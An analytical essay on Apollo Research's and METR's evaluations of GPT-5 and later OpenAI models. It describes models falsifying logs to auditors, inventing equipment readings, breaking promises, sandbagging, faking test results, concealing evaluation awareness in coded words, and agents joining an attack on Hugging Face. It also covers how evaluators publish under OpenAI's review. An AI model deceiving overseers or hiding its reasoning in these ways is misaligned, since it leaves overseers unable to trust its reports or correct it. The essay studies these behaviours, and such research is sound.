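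With a weak goal, GPT-5 could not plausibly claim that it had been told nothing else mattered, so it came up with convoluted reasons why a false reading was fine. In one run, when it had to report a refrigerator's temperature, it invented a "backup refrigerator" that the task never mentioned and made up a temperature for it. Apollo saw other rationalisations of this kind, in which GPT-5 recognised elsewhere in the same reasoning trace that the action was deceptive.

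This second pattern was rarer but is arguably more worrying. Developers can avoid the first by not telling the model that only one thing matters, but it is less clear what they should do about a model that makes up equipment.

Wording affected covert-action rates so much that they are hard to interpret without knowing how strongly the model was pushed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives Apollo's rate for GPT-5.4 Thinking as about 1% "in no-nudge settings". GPT-5's rate was 2.46%, but the two figures don't establish that deception more than halved. If GPT-5's average includes runs with a nudge, some of the difference comes from leaving such runs out of the later figure. Apollo's definition of a covert action was also worded differently by then, and covered information that users or developers "would consider important".

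o3, supposedly the more deceptive model, was almost always honest in this evaluation. Apollo points out that o3 made up for it elsewhere, which is why its average is higher. Suppose the strong-goal version counts as one of the 24 environments. It then contributes about 0.9 of GPT-5's 2.46 points, and in the other 23 environments GPT-5 averages about 1.7% against o3's 5.3%. On that assumption, GPT-5 was less than a third as deceptive as o3 in most of Apollo's tests and about twenty times as deceptive in this one.

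OpenAI's training may explain part of this. According to the system card, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't. The tasks included coding problems with a missing resource, web searches with broken tools, and questions about images that were not there. GPT-5 then did far better than o3 in tests of the same kind. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, for example, 9% of GPT-5's responses were deceptive, compared with 87% of o3's. But log falsification is a different problem, because the model can do the task and the honest answer is bad for the goal it has been given. Training a model to admit failure might not help much with that. This is a guess, and it does not explain why o3 was so honest here.

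For a company that wants an AI agent to file safety readings, this evaluation matters more than the average result, and replacing o3 with GPT-5 could have made things worse.

### The examples that Apollo and OpenAI chose

Apollo Research opens its account with three examples of GPT-5 evading oversight. The model submitted falsified measurements to auditors, broke explicit promises never to use forbidden tools, and sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on a test to keep its capabilities.

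OpenAI also used log falsification as its main illustration in the card, and gave the rates for both the weak goal and the strong one. It showed an honest run first and commented that GPT-5 is honest by default, which is a fair description of a model that told the truth in 97% of runs with a weak goal and 79% with a strong one. But the card's text omits o3's near-zero rate for the same test, so readers learn that GPT-5 was deceptive half as often as o3 overall, but not that it was deceptive more often than o3 in the one test OpenAI describes in detail.

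The card's text on Apollo's results also omits the broken promises and the sandbagging. Omitting the sandbagging is odd, since OpenAI put those results under the heading "Sandbagging".

OpenAI's summary ends by reporting that Apollo expected GPT-5's deception-related failures, such as deleting tests, inventing data and pretending to have solved tasks, to be comparable to those of other leading models. These failures are familiar to people who program with AI models, and they mostly amount to passing off bad work as good. Ordinary users would probably run into them more often than the deception of auditors that made Apollo's findings distinctive. Deceiving an auditor matters for different reasons than faking a unit test does.

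In the list of evaluations on its website, Apollo Research says that GPT-5 behaves deceptively in some scenarios and regularly reasons about the purpose of evaluations, but gives no percentages.

### OpenAI's comparison with ordinary use

OpenAI cautions that tests built to elicit deception do not predict normal use, and it cites its own measurement in support. Before the release, it ran a monitor over reasoning traces from a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of responses from a near-final version of GPT-5 and 4.8% of responses from o3.

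OpenAI checked the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. Its precision was 81%, which means that about four in five of the responses it flagged really were deceptive. Its recall was 84%, which means that it caught about five in six of the deceptive ones. To estimate the true rate, one can remove the false alarms and add back the misses:

```
GPT-5:  2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84 ≈ 2.0%
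o3:     4.8% × 0.81 / 0.84 ≈ 4.6%
```

The two kinds of error nearly cancel if the monitor's precision was the same in real conversations as in the internal set, but precision usually drops when deception is rarer. If 5% of the internal set was deceptive and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, the true rates would be about 1.3% for GPT-5 and 4.5% for o3. The monitor's errors therefore probably don't change the conclusion that GPT-5 deceived users less than o3 did.

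These figures are close to Apollo's revised ones, 2.46% for GPT-5 and 5.12% for o3. The similarity is surprising if Apollo's tests provoke deception and ordinary conversations don't.

The closeness is almost certainly a coincidence. The rate of deception in ordinary use depends on how often each situation comes up as well as on how the model behaves in it:

```
overall rate = sum over all situations of
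               (share of use) × (rate of deception in that situation)
```

Apollo measured how often GPT-5 acted deceptively in a few dozen situations, which it had picked because they might lead a model to deceive. It did not try to estimate how common those situations are. OpenAI's monitor measured the overall rate of deceptive responses, which was 2.1%. If one conversation in 10,000 resembled log falsification with a weak goal, GPT-5's 3% rate in that situation would add three deceptive responses per million to the total, far too few to notice in the overall rate.

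Most of the deception OpenAI found must therefore have been of other kinds. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions the model took, and acknowledges that some of the cases were relatively minor. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category, in which the model decided not to cite sources although the system prompt required it to, often because it had no relevant ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives a breakdown for GPT-5.2. Out of every 100,000 responses, about 268 presented information that the model's own reasoning indicated was untrue, 256 falsely claimed that the model had finished a task, and 244 presented something uncertain as certain.

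Another difference is that Apollo counted whole runs, in which a model may take many steps and have several chances to deceive, while OpenAI counted single responses.

A month after the card, OpenAI warned against this kind of comparison. It had trained o3 to follow a set of rules against scheming, which cut covert actions in tests like Apollo's from 13% to 0.4%. On a separate set of production-like conversations that might lead a model to deceive, this kind of training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI noted that the two reductions were not directly comparable because it had measured them differently, and that it did not fully understand why the second was so much smaller. One possible factor was that the models could tell they were in a test.

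The two measures diverged again with later models. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that, in real traffic, GPT-5.1 was deceptive 7.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 1.6%. Yet Apollo found the two models' propensity for scheming broadly comparable, so its tests alone would not have shown the nearly fivefold drop in everyday deception. A model could also become more honest in everyday use while becoming more willing to deceive an auditor.

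So OpenAI was right that Apollo's rates do not predict ordinary use. Later research also suggests that prompts chosen to be difficult are a poor guide to how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content had changed by at least half between one GPT-5-series model and the next. OpenAI's challenging prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 7 of them, about the same as chance. Replaying ordinary past conversations with the new model predicted the direction correctly in 12. This evidence is indirect because the cases involved content such as hate speech and violence, not deception.

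Even so, 2.1% is not a safe substitute for Apollo's findings. OpenAI measured it before releasing GPT-5, so it was a forecast, and such forecasts can be badly wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real figure was 35.2. They attributed most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

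A developer also learns very little about rare but serious deception by sampling ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at about one message in 200,000 and recommends adversarial tests for anything rarer. The main experiments used ChatGPT conversations and left out business accounts, the API, and OpenAI's coding agent. An AI agent with a tool for reporting to an auditor would most likely run in one of those excluded settings.

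## Whether GPT-5 behaved better when it noticed a test

If GPT-5 behaved better when it noticed a test, Apollo's rates of covert action would understate how often it deceives people elsewhere. In the system card, OpenAI reported "some correlational evidence" that GPT-5 partly adjusts its behaviour to whether it believes it is being evaluated. The model often reasoned about what a typical evaluation looks like or what the grader wants, but it did so less often in transcripts where it acted covertly. OpenAI added that GPT-5 still often schemed after considering that it might be in an evaluation.

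Apollo later repeated the analysis with improved graders and no longer considered the correlation clear evidence of this.

### Two kinds of awareness

In its later account, Apollo Research defined grader awareness as reasoning about the purpose of the environment and which behaviour earns a reward. It treated alignment-evaluation awareness as a subset of this, in which the model reasons that the environment is a test of alignment, honesty or ethics. For example, a model that wrote "hidden tests will probably check the output format" would show only grader awareness, while one that wrote "they want to see if I lie to the auditor" would show both.

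Apollo used o3 to classify the runs, and one instance of such reasoning anywhere in a run was enough. It found these rates for GPT-5:

| | All runs | Runs with covert action |
|---|---|---|
| Grader awareness | 48.0% | 72.4% |
| Alignment-evaluation awareness | 14.4% | 7.2% |

The two kinds of awareness point in opposite directions. One can use the table to compare how often GPT-5 acted covertly in aware runs and in all other runs:

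```
alignment-evaluation awareness:  (7.2 / 14.4) / (92.8 / 85.6)  ≈ 0.46
grader awareness:                (72.4 / 48.0) / (27.6 / 52.0) ≈ 2.8
```

On Apollo's revised measures of test awareness, GPT-5 was less than half as likely to act covertly in runs where it mentioned an alignment test (the narrow sense of awareness), but nearly three times as likely in runs where it reasoned about grading.

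The result for grader awareness makes sense if GPT-5 sometimes thought the grader wanted it to finish the task no matter what. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) points out that a model can recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it must follow every instruction to pass.

Apollo had changed its method since the system card. It rewrote the o3 grader's prompt to target the reasoning it had seen and to separate the two kinds of awareness more clearly. The new prompt for grader awareness is also somewhat broader than the one Apollo used for "broad evaluation awareness" in the card, so the 48% is not simply a corrected version of the earlier figure. Apollo also applied its stricter definition of covert action to the Impossible Coding Task, where GPT-5 rarely mentioned an alignment test. This change by itself weakened the negative correlation.

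### How pooling can create a correlation

Apollo changed its mind mainly because its environments differed greatly from one another. If the environments that look more like tests also elicit less deception, awareness and honesty will be correlated even if awareness has no effect on honesty.

Suppose a model does 1,000 runs in each of two invented environments. One is an ethics quiz, which looks like a test and offers little reason to cheat. The other is a coding job, which looks like real work and is hard to finish honestly.

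| | Covert actions in runs that mention a test | Covert actions in runs that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics quiz | 4 of 400 (1%) | 6 of 600 (1%) |
| Coding job | 20 of 100 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| Both together | 24 of 500 (4.8%) | 186 of 1,500 (12.4%) |

Within each environment, the model is equally likely to act covertly whether or not it mentions a test. Pooling the runs makes it seem less than half as likely to act covertly when it mentions one. The card's comparison would be misleading here too, since it would show the model mentioning a test in 25% of all runs but only 11% of covert runs.

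### Whether this explains Apollo's result

Apollo Research reports these correlations between alignment-evaluation awareness and covert action:

| What Apollo compared | Correlation (*r*) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3,110 runs, pooled | −0.051 | 0.004 |
| 22 environments, each treated as one data point | 0.014 | 0.488 |
| Runs within one environment, Covert Rule Violation | 0.271 | below 0.001 |

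*r* runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship, and *p* is the chance of seeing a correlation at least this strong if no correlation really existed. Apollo generally found no significant relationship in the other environments.

The pooled correlation is statistically significant but tiny. If Apollo calculated it in the usual way for two yes-or-no variables, it fits the awareness rates only if about 180 of the 3,110 runs were covert. About 13 of those would have mentioned an alignment test, which is about 13 fewer than the 26 expected if covert behavior and mentioning a test were unrelated.

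Apollo says that differences between environments explain it, but the figures don't plainly support that. In the invented example, the environment with more awareness has less covert action, so the correlation between environments is negative. If the same thing had happened in Apollo's tests, the correlation across the 22 environments should also be negative. Apollo found that it was almost exactly zero and, if anything, positive.

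The figures may differ because the environments contributed different numbers of runs. An environment with more runs has more weight in the pooled analysis, but not when each environment is a single data point. Environments with a lot of covert action probably contributed more than their share of runs, since 180 covert runs out of 3,110 is 5.8%, more than twice the 2.46% that Apollo reports as GPT-5's average across environments. If GPT-5 also rarely mentioned alignment tests in those environments, they could have produced the pooled correlation.

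It is also possible that awareness made GPT-5 slightly more honest within environments, but that Apollo had too few runs in each to detect the effect. With about 140 runs per environment, a correlation would have to reach about 0.17 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation in an environment were −0.05, Apollo would miss it about nine times in ten. A better test would compare aware and unaware runs within each environment and combine the results into one estimate, but Apollo does not report such a test.

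The *p*-value for the 22 environments is also odd. An ordinary two-sided test of a correlation of 0.014 with 22 data points gives a *p*-value of about 0.95, not 0.488. Apollo may have used a one-sided test, which would give about 0.475, or one of the two numbers may be a mistake. A two-sided *p*-value of 0.488 would require a correlation of about 0.16 or −0.16, and −0.16 would fit Apollo's explanation better. The correlation isn't statistically significant in any of these cases.

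In Covert Rule Violation, GPT-5 was more likely to act covertly in runs where it mentioned an alignment test, and this positive correlation is harder to attribute to chance. If there were no real effect in any of the 22 environments, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.001 would be about 2%. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on Apollo's work with OpenAI, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) describes environments like Covert Rule Violation, where the model gets a task and a rule it more or less has to break to finish the task.

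This doesn't mean that noticing the test made GPT-5 less honest. Apollo observed that the model reasoned much more deeply about the ethical conflict in runs where it took the covert action. More reasoning gives a model more chances to mention a test, and one mention was enough for o3 to count the run as aware. This could explain some of the high grader awareness in covert runs.

### What Apollo withdrew and what it kept

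Apollo withdrew only the inference it had drawn from the correlation. It still says it cannot rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in Apollo's evaluations than in other environments or in real use, because the model often reasons about grading and sometimes recognises an alignment test. In the card, OpenAI similarly wrote that this reasoning made it harder to tell whether GPT-5 really preferred honesty or was only trying to pass, a concern that does not depend on the correlation.

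Apollo was right to withdraw the inference, even if its explanation is incomplete, because a correlation this small could have several causes. The latest archived copy of the full card, from 30 May 2026, still has the original sentence about correlational evidence, although OpenAI had added a section to the card that April. OpenAI's separate web page introducing the card had no correction notice in September 2026. The original wording was cautious ("some" evidence, "partially"), so the card is more out of date here than badly wrong, but a reader would reasonably assume that Apollo still stood behind the inference.

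### Experiments that change the model's reasoning

Apollo said it would like to test the effect of awareness directly, by changing how obviously an environment is a test or by inserting or suppressing awareness in GPT-5's reasoning. Apollo and OpenAI had already edited reasoning this way in their joint anti-scheming study, which OpenAI published in September 2025. The study mainly tested o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI notes that the work predates GPT-5.

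In one experiment, the researchers took reasoning traces in which the model had recognised a test. They removed that reasoning and had the model continue, resampling until no trace of awareness was left. According to Hobbhahn, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. In the reverse experiment, they took traces without any such reasoning, inserted some from another transcript and let the model carry on. Covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. (The 13% is not o3's overall rate in the study, which happened to be the same.)

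This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers themselves changed the model's awareness of being tested. But a sentence such as "this may be a test of my honesty" also mentions honesty, so inserting it could remind the model of its rules as well as of the test. Inserting a sentence about honesty that doesn't mention a test would be a useful control.

The effect was also only partial, since covert actions still occurred at a rate of 18% after the researchers inserted awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) suggests that the models may be weighing several things at once, or that deleting the visible reasoning may leave some hidden awareness behind. It also describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved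 more. This is what one would expect if awareness had been restraining it, although Hobbhahn thinks questions about causation remain.

Voiced awareness probably explains little of GPT-5's improvement over o3. If removing awareness had the same proportional effect on GPT-5 as in the joint study, it would have nearly doubled covert action in the runs where GPT-5 mentioned an alignment test. But GPT-5 mentioned such a test in only 7.2% of its covert runs, so its overall rate of covert action would have risen only from 2.46% to 2.6%, compared with 5.12% for o3. GPT-5 acted covertly in about 1.2% of the runs where it mentioned an alignment test. Without awareness, that rate would have had to be about 20% for voiced awareness to explain the whole difference between the two models.

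### Awareness that a model does not put into words

That calculation leaves out any run in which GPT-5 recognised the test without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to think this happens. It reports that awareness was detectable in the internal activity of six models with publicly available weights, but that the models expressed it only partially in their outputs. OpenAI has not released GPT-5's weights, so outsiders cannot examine its internal activity in the same way.

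A grader can also miss a model's awareness of being tested when the model expresses it by using words in unusual ways. OpenAI studied an experimental version of o3 partway through training and found that it increasingly used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking its work. Researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to discover this. The model also used "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. OpenAI suggests that GPT-5 may have been doing the same when it seemed to attribute METR's tests to the wrong organisation. If so, it recognised tests somewhat better than its apparent mistakes implied.

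Further training can make a model's awareness of a test less visible without necessarily removing it. In the Log Falsification test, the experimental version of o3 reasoned about oversight or feedback in 54.9% of runs and misbehaved in 95.2%. In the released version, these rates were 2.7% and 0.7%. OpenAI could not say whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had learned not to write such reasoning down.

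The same problem makes it hard to compare later models. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of runs, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade outlet Forkast. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have mentioned fewer of those it did recognise. Other developers' models also recognise tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 54% of runs on Apollo's strictest measure, and Hobbhahn said that he could no longer trust its results. In May 2026 Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had yet seen (*Scheming research*).

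One way to look for hidden awareness is to tell the model that it is being tested. If it already knew, the announcement should make no difference. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment like this on models whose answers favoured their own values. Telling the models they were being evaluated greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them, so the paper concludes that hidden awareness was unlikely to have caused the bias. Apollo could run the same test on GPT-5 without access to its weights. If covert action fell sharply after the announcement, GPT-5 probably had not recognised most of the tests before. If covert action stayed the same, either GPT-5 had already recognised the tests or knowing about them did not affect its behaviour.

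Researchers can also change what a model believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of the same model on invented papers and news articles. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded honesty while OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. In the other's, it was the reverse. The researchers then measured how much the model's honesty depended on the grader:

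```
grader gap = honesty when the grader rewards honesty
             − honesty when the grader rewards finishing the task
```

A model that ignores graders should have a gap near zero, or a negative one if it sides with the leadership. The gap was small for a version of o3 from early in training but large for a later version, both in Log Falsification and in a test where the model had to break a promise to finish a coding task. The later version was therefore honest partly because it thought honesty would earn a reward. OpenAI had not yet given these versions any safety training, so the result may not hold for the released o3. GPT-5 was not part of the experiment, but it would be a natural model to test next because it falsified logs and broke promises in Apollo's tests.

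### Making the test more realistic

Apollo's other proposed experiment was to vary how obviously an environment is a test. Real conversations are one source of realistic material. When Williams and colleagues replayed past ChatGPT conversations with new models, the models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. But few ordinary conversations give a model the chance to deceive an auditor.

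In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and other models in realistic scenarios. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another AI model played the users and simulated the tools' results. To make the scenarios convincing, the UK's AISI copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

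AISI found no sabotage by GPT-5 or the three Claude models it tested. An AI grader flagged a few runs, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and judged them all false alarms. GPT-5 rarely refused to help, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused safety research they considered inappropriate.

The simulation was realistic, at least for ordinary work. AISI took tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code, ran them through the simulation and asked the Claude models to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the situations were unusually sensitive, a problem that better simulated tools and users won't fix. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, since companies probably don't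 yet use models for such high-stakes work.

The study leaves mostly open whether GPT-5 behaved better when it noticed a test. GPT-5 never mentioned being in a test, whereas it did so in 14.4% of runs in Apollo's evaluations. But AISI could not read GPT-5's reasoning traces, and the model wrote little else while using tools, so it could have recognised every scenario as a test without AISI knowing. AISI also left GPT-5 out of its experiments on whether models can tell tests from real work. No model sabotaged anything, so there was no misbehaviour to compare between more and less realistic scenarios. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might not catch a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of getting away with it.

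## OpenAI's right to review what the evaluators published

METR and Apollo each published more about GPT-5 than OpenAI put in the system card, but OpenAI restricted what they could publish. In November 2025, OpenAI explained that its outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and that it reviews and approves what they publish. It cited METR's GPT-5 report as an example of a publication it had reviewed, and printed excerpts from its contracts in an appendix.

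OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and doesn't say who signed which. They seem to come from at least two contracts, since some use "Supplier" for the evaluator and another uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party". METR and Apollo probably worked under similar terms, but not necessarily identical ones.

### What the contracts require

Under one excerpt, an evaluator may use its work for noncommercial research and publication, but it needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything and OpenAI's written permission to reveal confidential information. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the planned publication date.

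GPT-5 transcripts arguably stopped being confidential on 7 August 2025, when the model came out. But the definition also covers "versions and snapshots", so the outputs of an early test version or the helpful-only GPT-5 stay confidential if OpenAI never releases that version.

Another excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential, so an evaluator might need OpenAI's permission even to describe them.

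In a third excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets. If METR signed this version, it could publish some of what OpenAI told it about GPT-5 in the summer of 2027. But details of how OpenAI trains its models could well count as trade secrets, and outsiders would need those details most to check METR's reasoning.

### Which findings needed approval

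The third excerpt exempts results obtained on the version of a model that OpenAI has released to the public. OpenAI described a similar rule for o3 in its answers to a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Evaluators could publish without approval if they independently tested the released model, but they needed approval to publish anything from the testing period before release.

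Under a strict reading, the same number could need approval or not depending on when the evaluator obtained it. METR described its own position a little more loosely in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it said it could freely publish the parts that "depended only on access that is now public". The difference hardly matters in practice, because OpenAI would gain little by blocking a result that METR could soon reproduce with public access.

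If these terms applied to GPT-5, the main findings divide roughly like this:

| Finding | What the evaluator needed | Free to publish after release? |
|---|---|---|
| A 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes | The model and METR's tasks | Yes, at least after a rerun on the public model |
| False reports to an auditor in 3% or 21% of runs | The model and Apollo's test | Yes, at least after a rerun on the public model |
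| No clear evidence of sandbagging in 789 runs | Reasoning traces | No |
| Mentions of an alignment test in 14.4% of runs | Reasoning traces | No |
| Covert action by the helpful-only model in 28% of runs | A model that OpenAI never released | No |
| Nothing in training that would make the results misleading | OpenAI's private answers | No |

The contracts also exempt information that becomes public by other means. OpenAI's system card included the helpful-only figure, a summary of OpenAI's answers to METR and several examples of GPT-5's reasoning, so the evaluators could presumably repeat those.

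OpenAI's approval therefore mattered less for findings about what GPT-5 could do than for findings about why it behaved as it did. Without approval, METR could still have told the public how long a task GPT-5 could manage, but it could not have given its best reasons for thinking that the model hadn't failed on purpose. The same would be true of an alarming result. Anyone with enough time and money can show that a public model has a dangerous ability, but evidence that the model was hiding that ability would probably be in its reasoning traces.

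### Three accounts of what the review was for

The contract excerpts require OpenAI's "review and approval" and do not limit its reasons for refusing. In the accompanying post, OpenAI says it reviews publications for "confidentiality and factual accuracy". METR describes an even narrower review, under an "informal understanding" that OpenAI was checking for confidentiality and intellectual property, and was not approving conclusions about safety or risk.

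If METR had written that GPT-5 was sandbagging and OpenAI thought METR had misread the traces, OpenAI's reviewers would have had no say over the claim on METR's understanding of the review. On OpenAI's description, they could have called the claim a factual error, and under the contract they could have objected without a reason. In an actual dispute over such a claim, the written contract would presumably have prevailed over the informal understanding.

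METR also said that OpenAI's communications team and its lawyers had to approve the Codex-Max report. The communications team's involvement seems slightly inconsistent with a review purely for trade secrets, though the team may simply want to know what is coming out on launch day.

METR says it made no changes to the "conclusions, takeaways or tone" of its Codex-Max report because of the review, nor any other changes that it considered problematic. But it acknowledged that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight or rely on METR to hold OpenAI accountable. In June 2026, METR attached an almost identical note to its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

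### What METR took out of the GPT-5 report

METR's GPT-5 report has a note on independence too, according to Lucas Sato, a METR employee who answered questions about the report on LessWrong. He wrote that METR had redacted:

- additional details and specific language about the assurance checklist
- some longer extracts from reasoning traces
- some context about an interim report that METR shared with OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the release.

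Sato said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought the review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

The first redaction is probably the most significant. OpenAI worded its published assurances carefully, and a reader who could see the full answers might be able to tell whether the qualifiers hid anything. METR also found some of GPT-5's traces hard to interpret, and the longer extracts would have let readers judge how hard. Still, Sato's list is much better than a bare statement that METR had removed something, because readers can see which parts of the argument they are taking on trust.

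### What Apollo has said about its terms

Apollo does not appear to have said whether OpenAI reviewed its account of GPT-5. OpenAI's examples of publications it had reviewed include Apollo's report on o1, an earlier reasoning model, but not the one on GPT-5. If Apollo's contract required its terms to be kept confidential, Apollo may not have been free to discuss them.

Apollo has published its general policies. An early one, *Security at Apollo Research*, says that a non-disclosure agreement should cover everyone involved in a collaboration, and that a leak of a developer's secrets could threaten Apollo's existence. To reduce this risk, Apollo suggested hiding the developer's name even from its own researchers, who would see only "model 1". In its later norms, Apollo says that it redacts sensitive information and doesn't accept work that would misrepresent its results. Apollo could therefore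 refuse to take part in a misleading publication, but the policy doesn't give it the right to publish accurate results over a developer's objections.

OpenAI probably approved Apollo Research's account of GPT-5, because it includes results from the helpful-only model and from reasoning traces. If so, OpenAI let Apollo publish corrections to the system card. That is weak evidence that OpenAI tolerates criticism, since the corrections mostly made GPT-5 look slightly better. The stronger evidence is that Apollo could report the broken promises and the deliberate underperformance, which the card's text leaves out.

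### Payment, credits and working relationships

METR declines the payment that OpenAI offers all its assessors, but it uses access and tokens that companies provide. OpenAI's definition of compensation includes subsidising the cost of using its models, for instance through API credits, so by that definition METR does accept compensation. How much independence METR gains by declining payment therefore depends partly on whether this support counts as payment.

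METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, estimates that METR used about $400,000 in free credits. METR can't pay salaries with credits, and it spent most of these on analysing a huge number of transcripts from OpenAI's own agents. But it also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, so they benefit it beyond the evaluation at hand. METR is stricter about cash and doesn't accept donations even from employees of frontier AI companies.

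Apollo generally asks for a fair market price. It refuses work where the fee depends on the outcome, turns down other grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and recuses staff with a financial interest in them. Neither Apollo nor OpenAI appears to have published what OpenAI paid, if anything, for the GPT-5 evaluation.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer to invite it back. In its report on the February to March 2026 assessment of four companies, METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships had affected both the design of the exercise and its judgment calls. It had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions. Any careful author leaves out weak and irrelevant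 claims, but METR might apply this rule more strictly to unflattering claims than to flattering ones.

### Whether the access was worth the restrictions

The best argument for the review is that METR would probably have learned much less without it. OpenAI is unlikely to give raw reasoning traces and facts about training to someone who can publish them at will. METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its results. METR also thinks that evaluators can try new methods more easily outside a formal oversight relationship.

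METR's terms had already improved by then. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, which METR later said gave it no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. A public report with some redactions is a big improvement over those terms.

The argument against this right is that the public sees only the reports that OpenAI approved. METR's statements that the review changed nothing are credible, but they can only cover published reports. If OpenAI had blocked a conclusion, readers might have seen a less complete report, or none, without learning why. An evaluator may also soften a draft before OpenAI reviews it.

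The review probably kept little information about GPT-5 from readers. METR's conclusions were reassuring, so OpenAI had no obvious motive to block them. For the same reason, the GPT-5 case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would use its power. METR's report on Sol is slightly better evidence, since OpenAI approved a text that described the model as cheating and concealing misbehaviour.

The Hugging Face investigation in August 2026 was harder still because it concerned a serious and embarrassing failure. OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI had quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR included marked paraphrases of some of the others. METR also edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response to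 OpenAI's feedback. It said that OpenAI's review of the Codex-Max evaluation had not led to such changes. METR was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future.

Even so, METR published the central finding, that about 700 agents had joined an attack on another company. So OpenAI did not use its powers to suppress the worst facts, but it did have some influence over how METR reported them.

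### Later terms and OpenAI's guidance

METR had better terms in the four-company assessment. Each company could decide which of its own secrets METR could disclose, but none had a right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. These terms protected trade secrets about as well as the GPT-5 terms did, while giving the companies much less control over the conclusions. But the evaluation of Sol a month later again needed OpenAI's approval.

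Both the four-company report and the Hugging Face report open with a "redaction summary statement", in which METR says whether the companies removed anything important to its conclusions, other than the redactions noted in the text. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what is important, but a company that insists on a damaging redaction now risks METR saying so publicly.

OpenAI set out its own views on what evaluators should publish in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which came out that May. It recommends that evaluators report:

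- what claim they were testing, and with what tasks
- which model, tools and safeguards they used
- how much computation and how many attempts they allowed
- how they tried to get the best performance out of the model
- how they checked for cheating, sandbagging, test awareness and other problems.

All this is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The playbook does not say who decides whether a concern is valid, or whether evaluators should tell readers when they have left something out. It also sets aside how outsiders should evaluate a model's propensities, the main subject of Apollo's work on GPT-5.

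The exception could cover some of the most important evidence, as one of OpenAI's examples shows. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where a high score might lead to the model losing abilities or not being released. GPT-5.5 answered almost all of them correctly, but its reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of those runs, compared with none of the runs without that threat. This makes the high score weaker evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging. OpenAI presents this as an example of good reporting, and it is. But under contract terms like those OpenAI published in 2025, Apollo would have needed OpenAI's permission to include the 52% figure.
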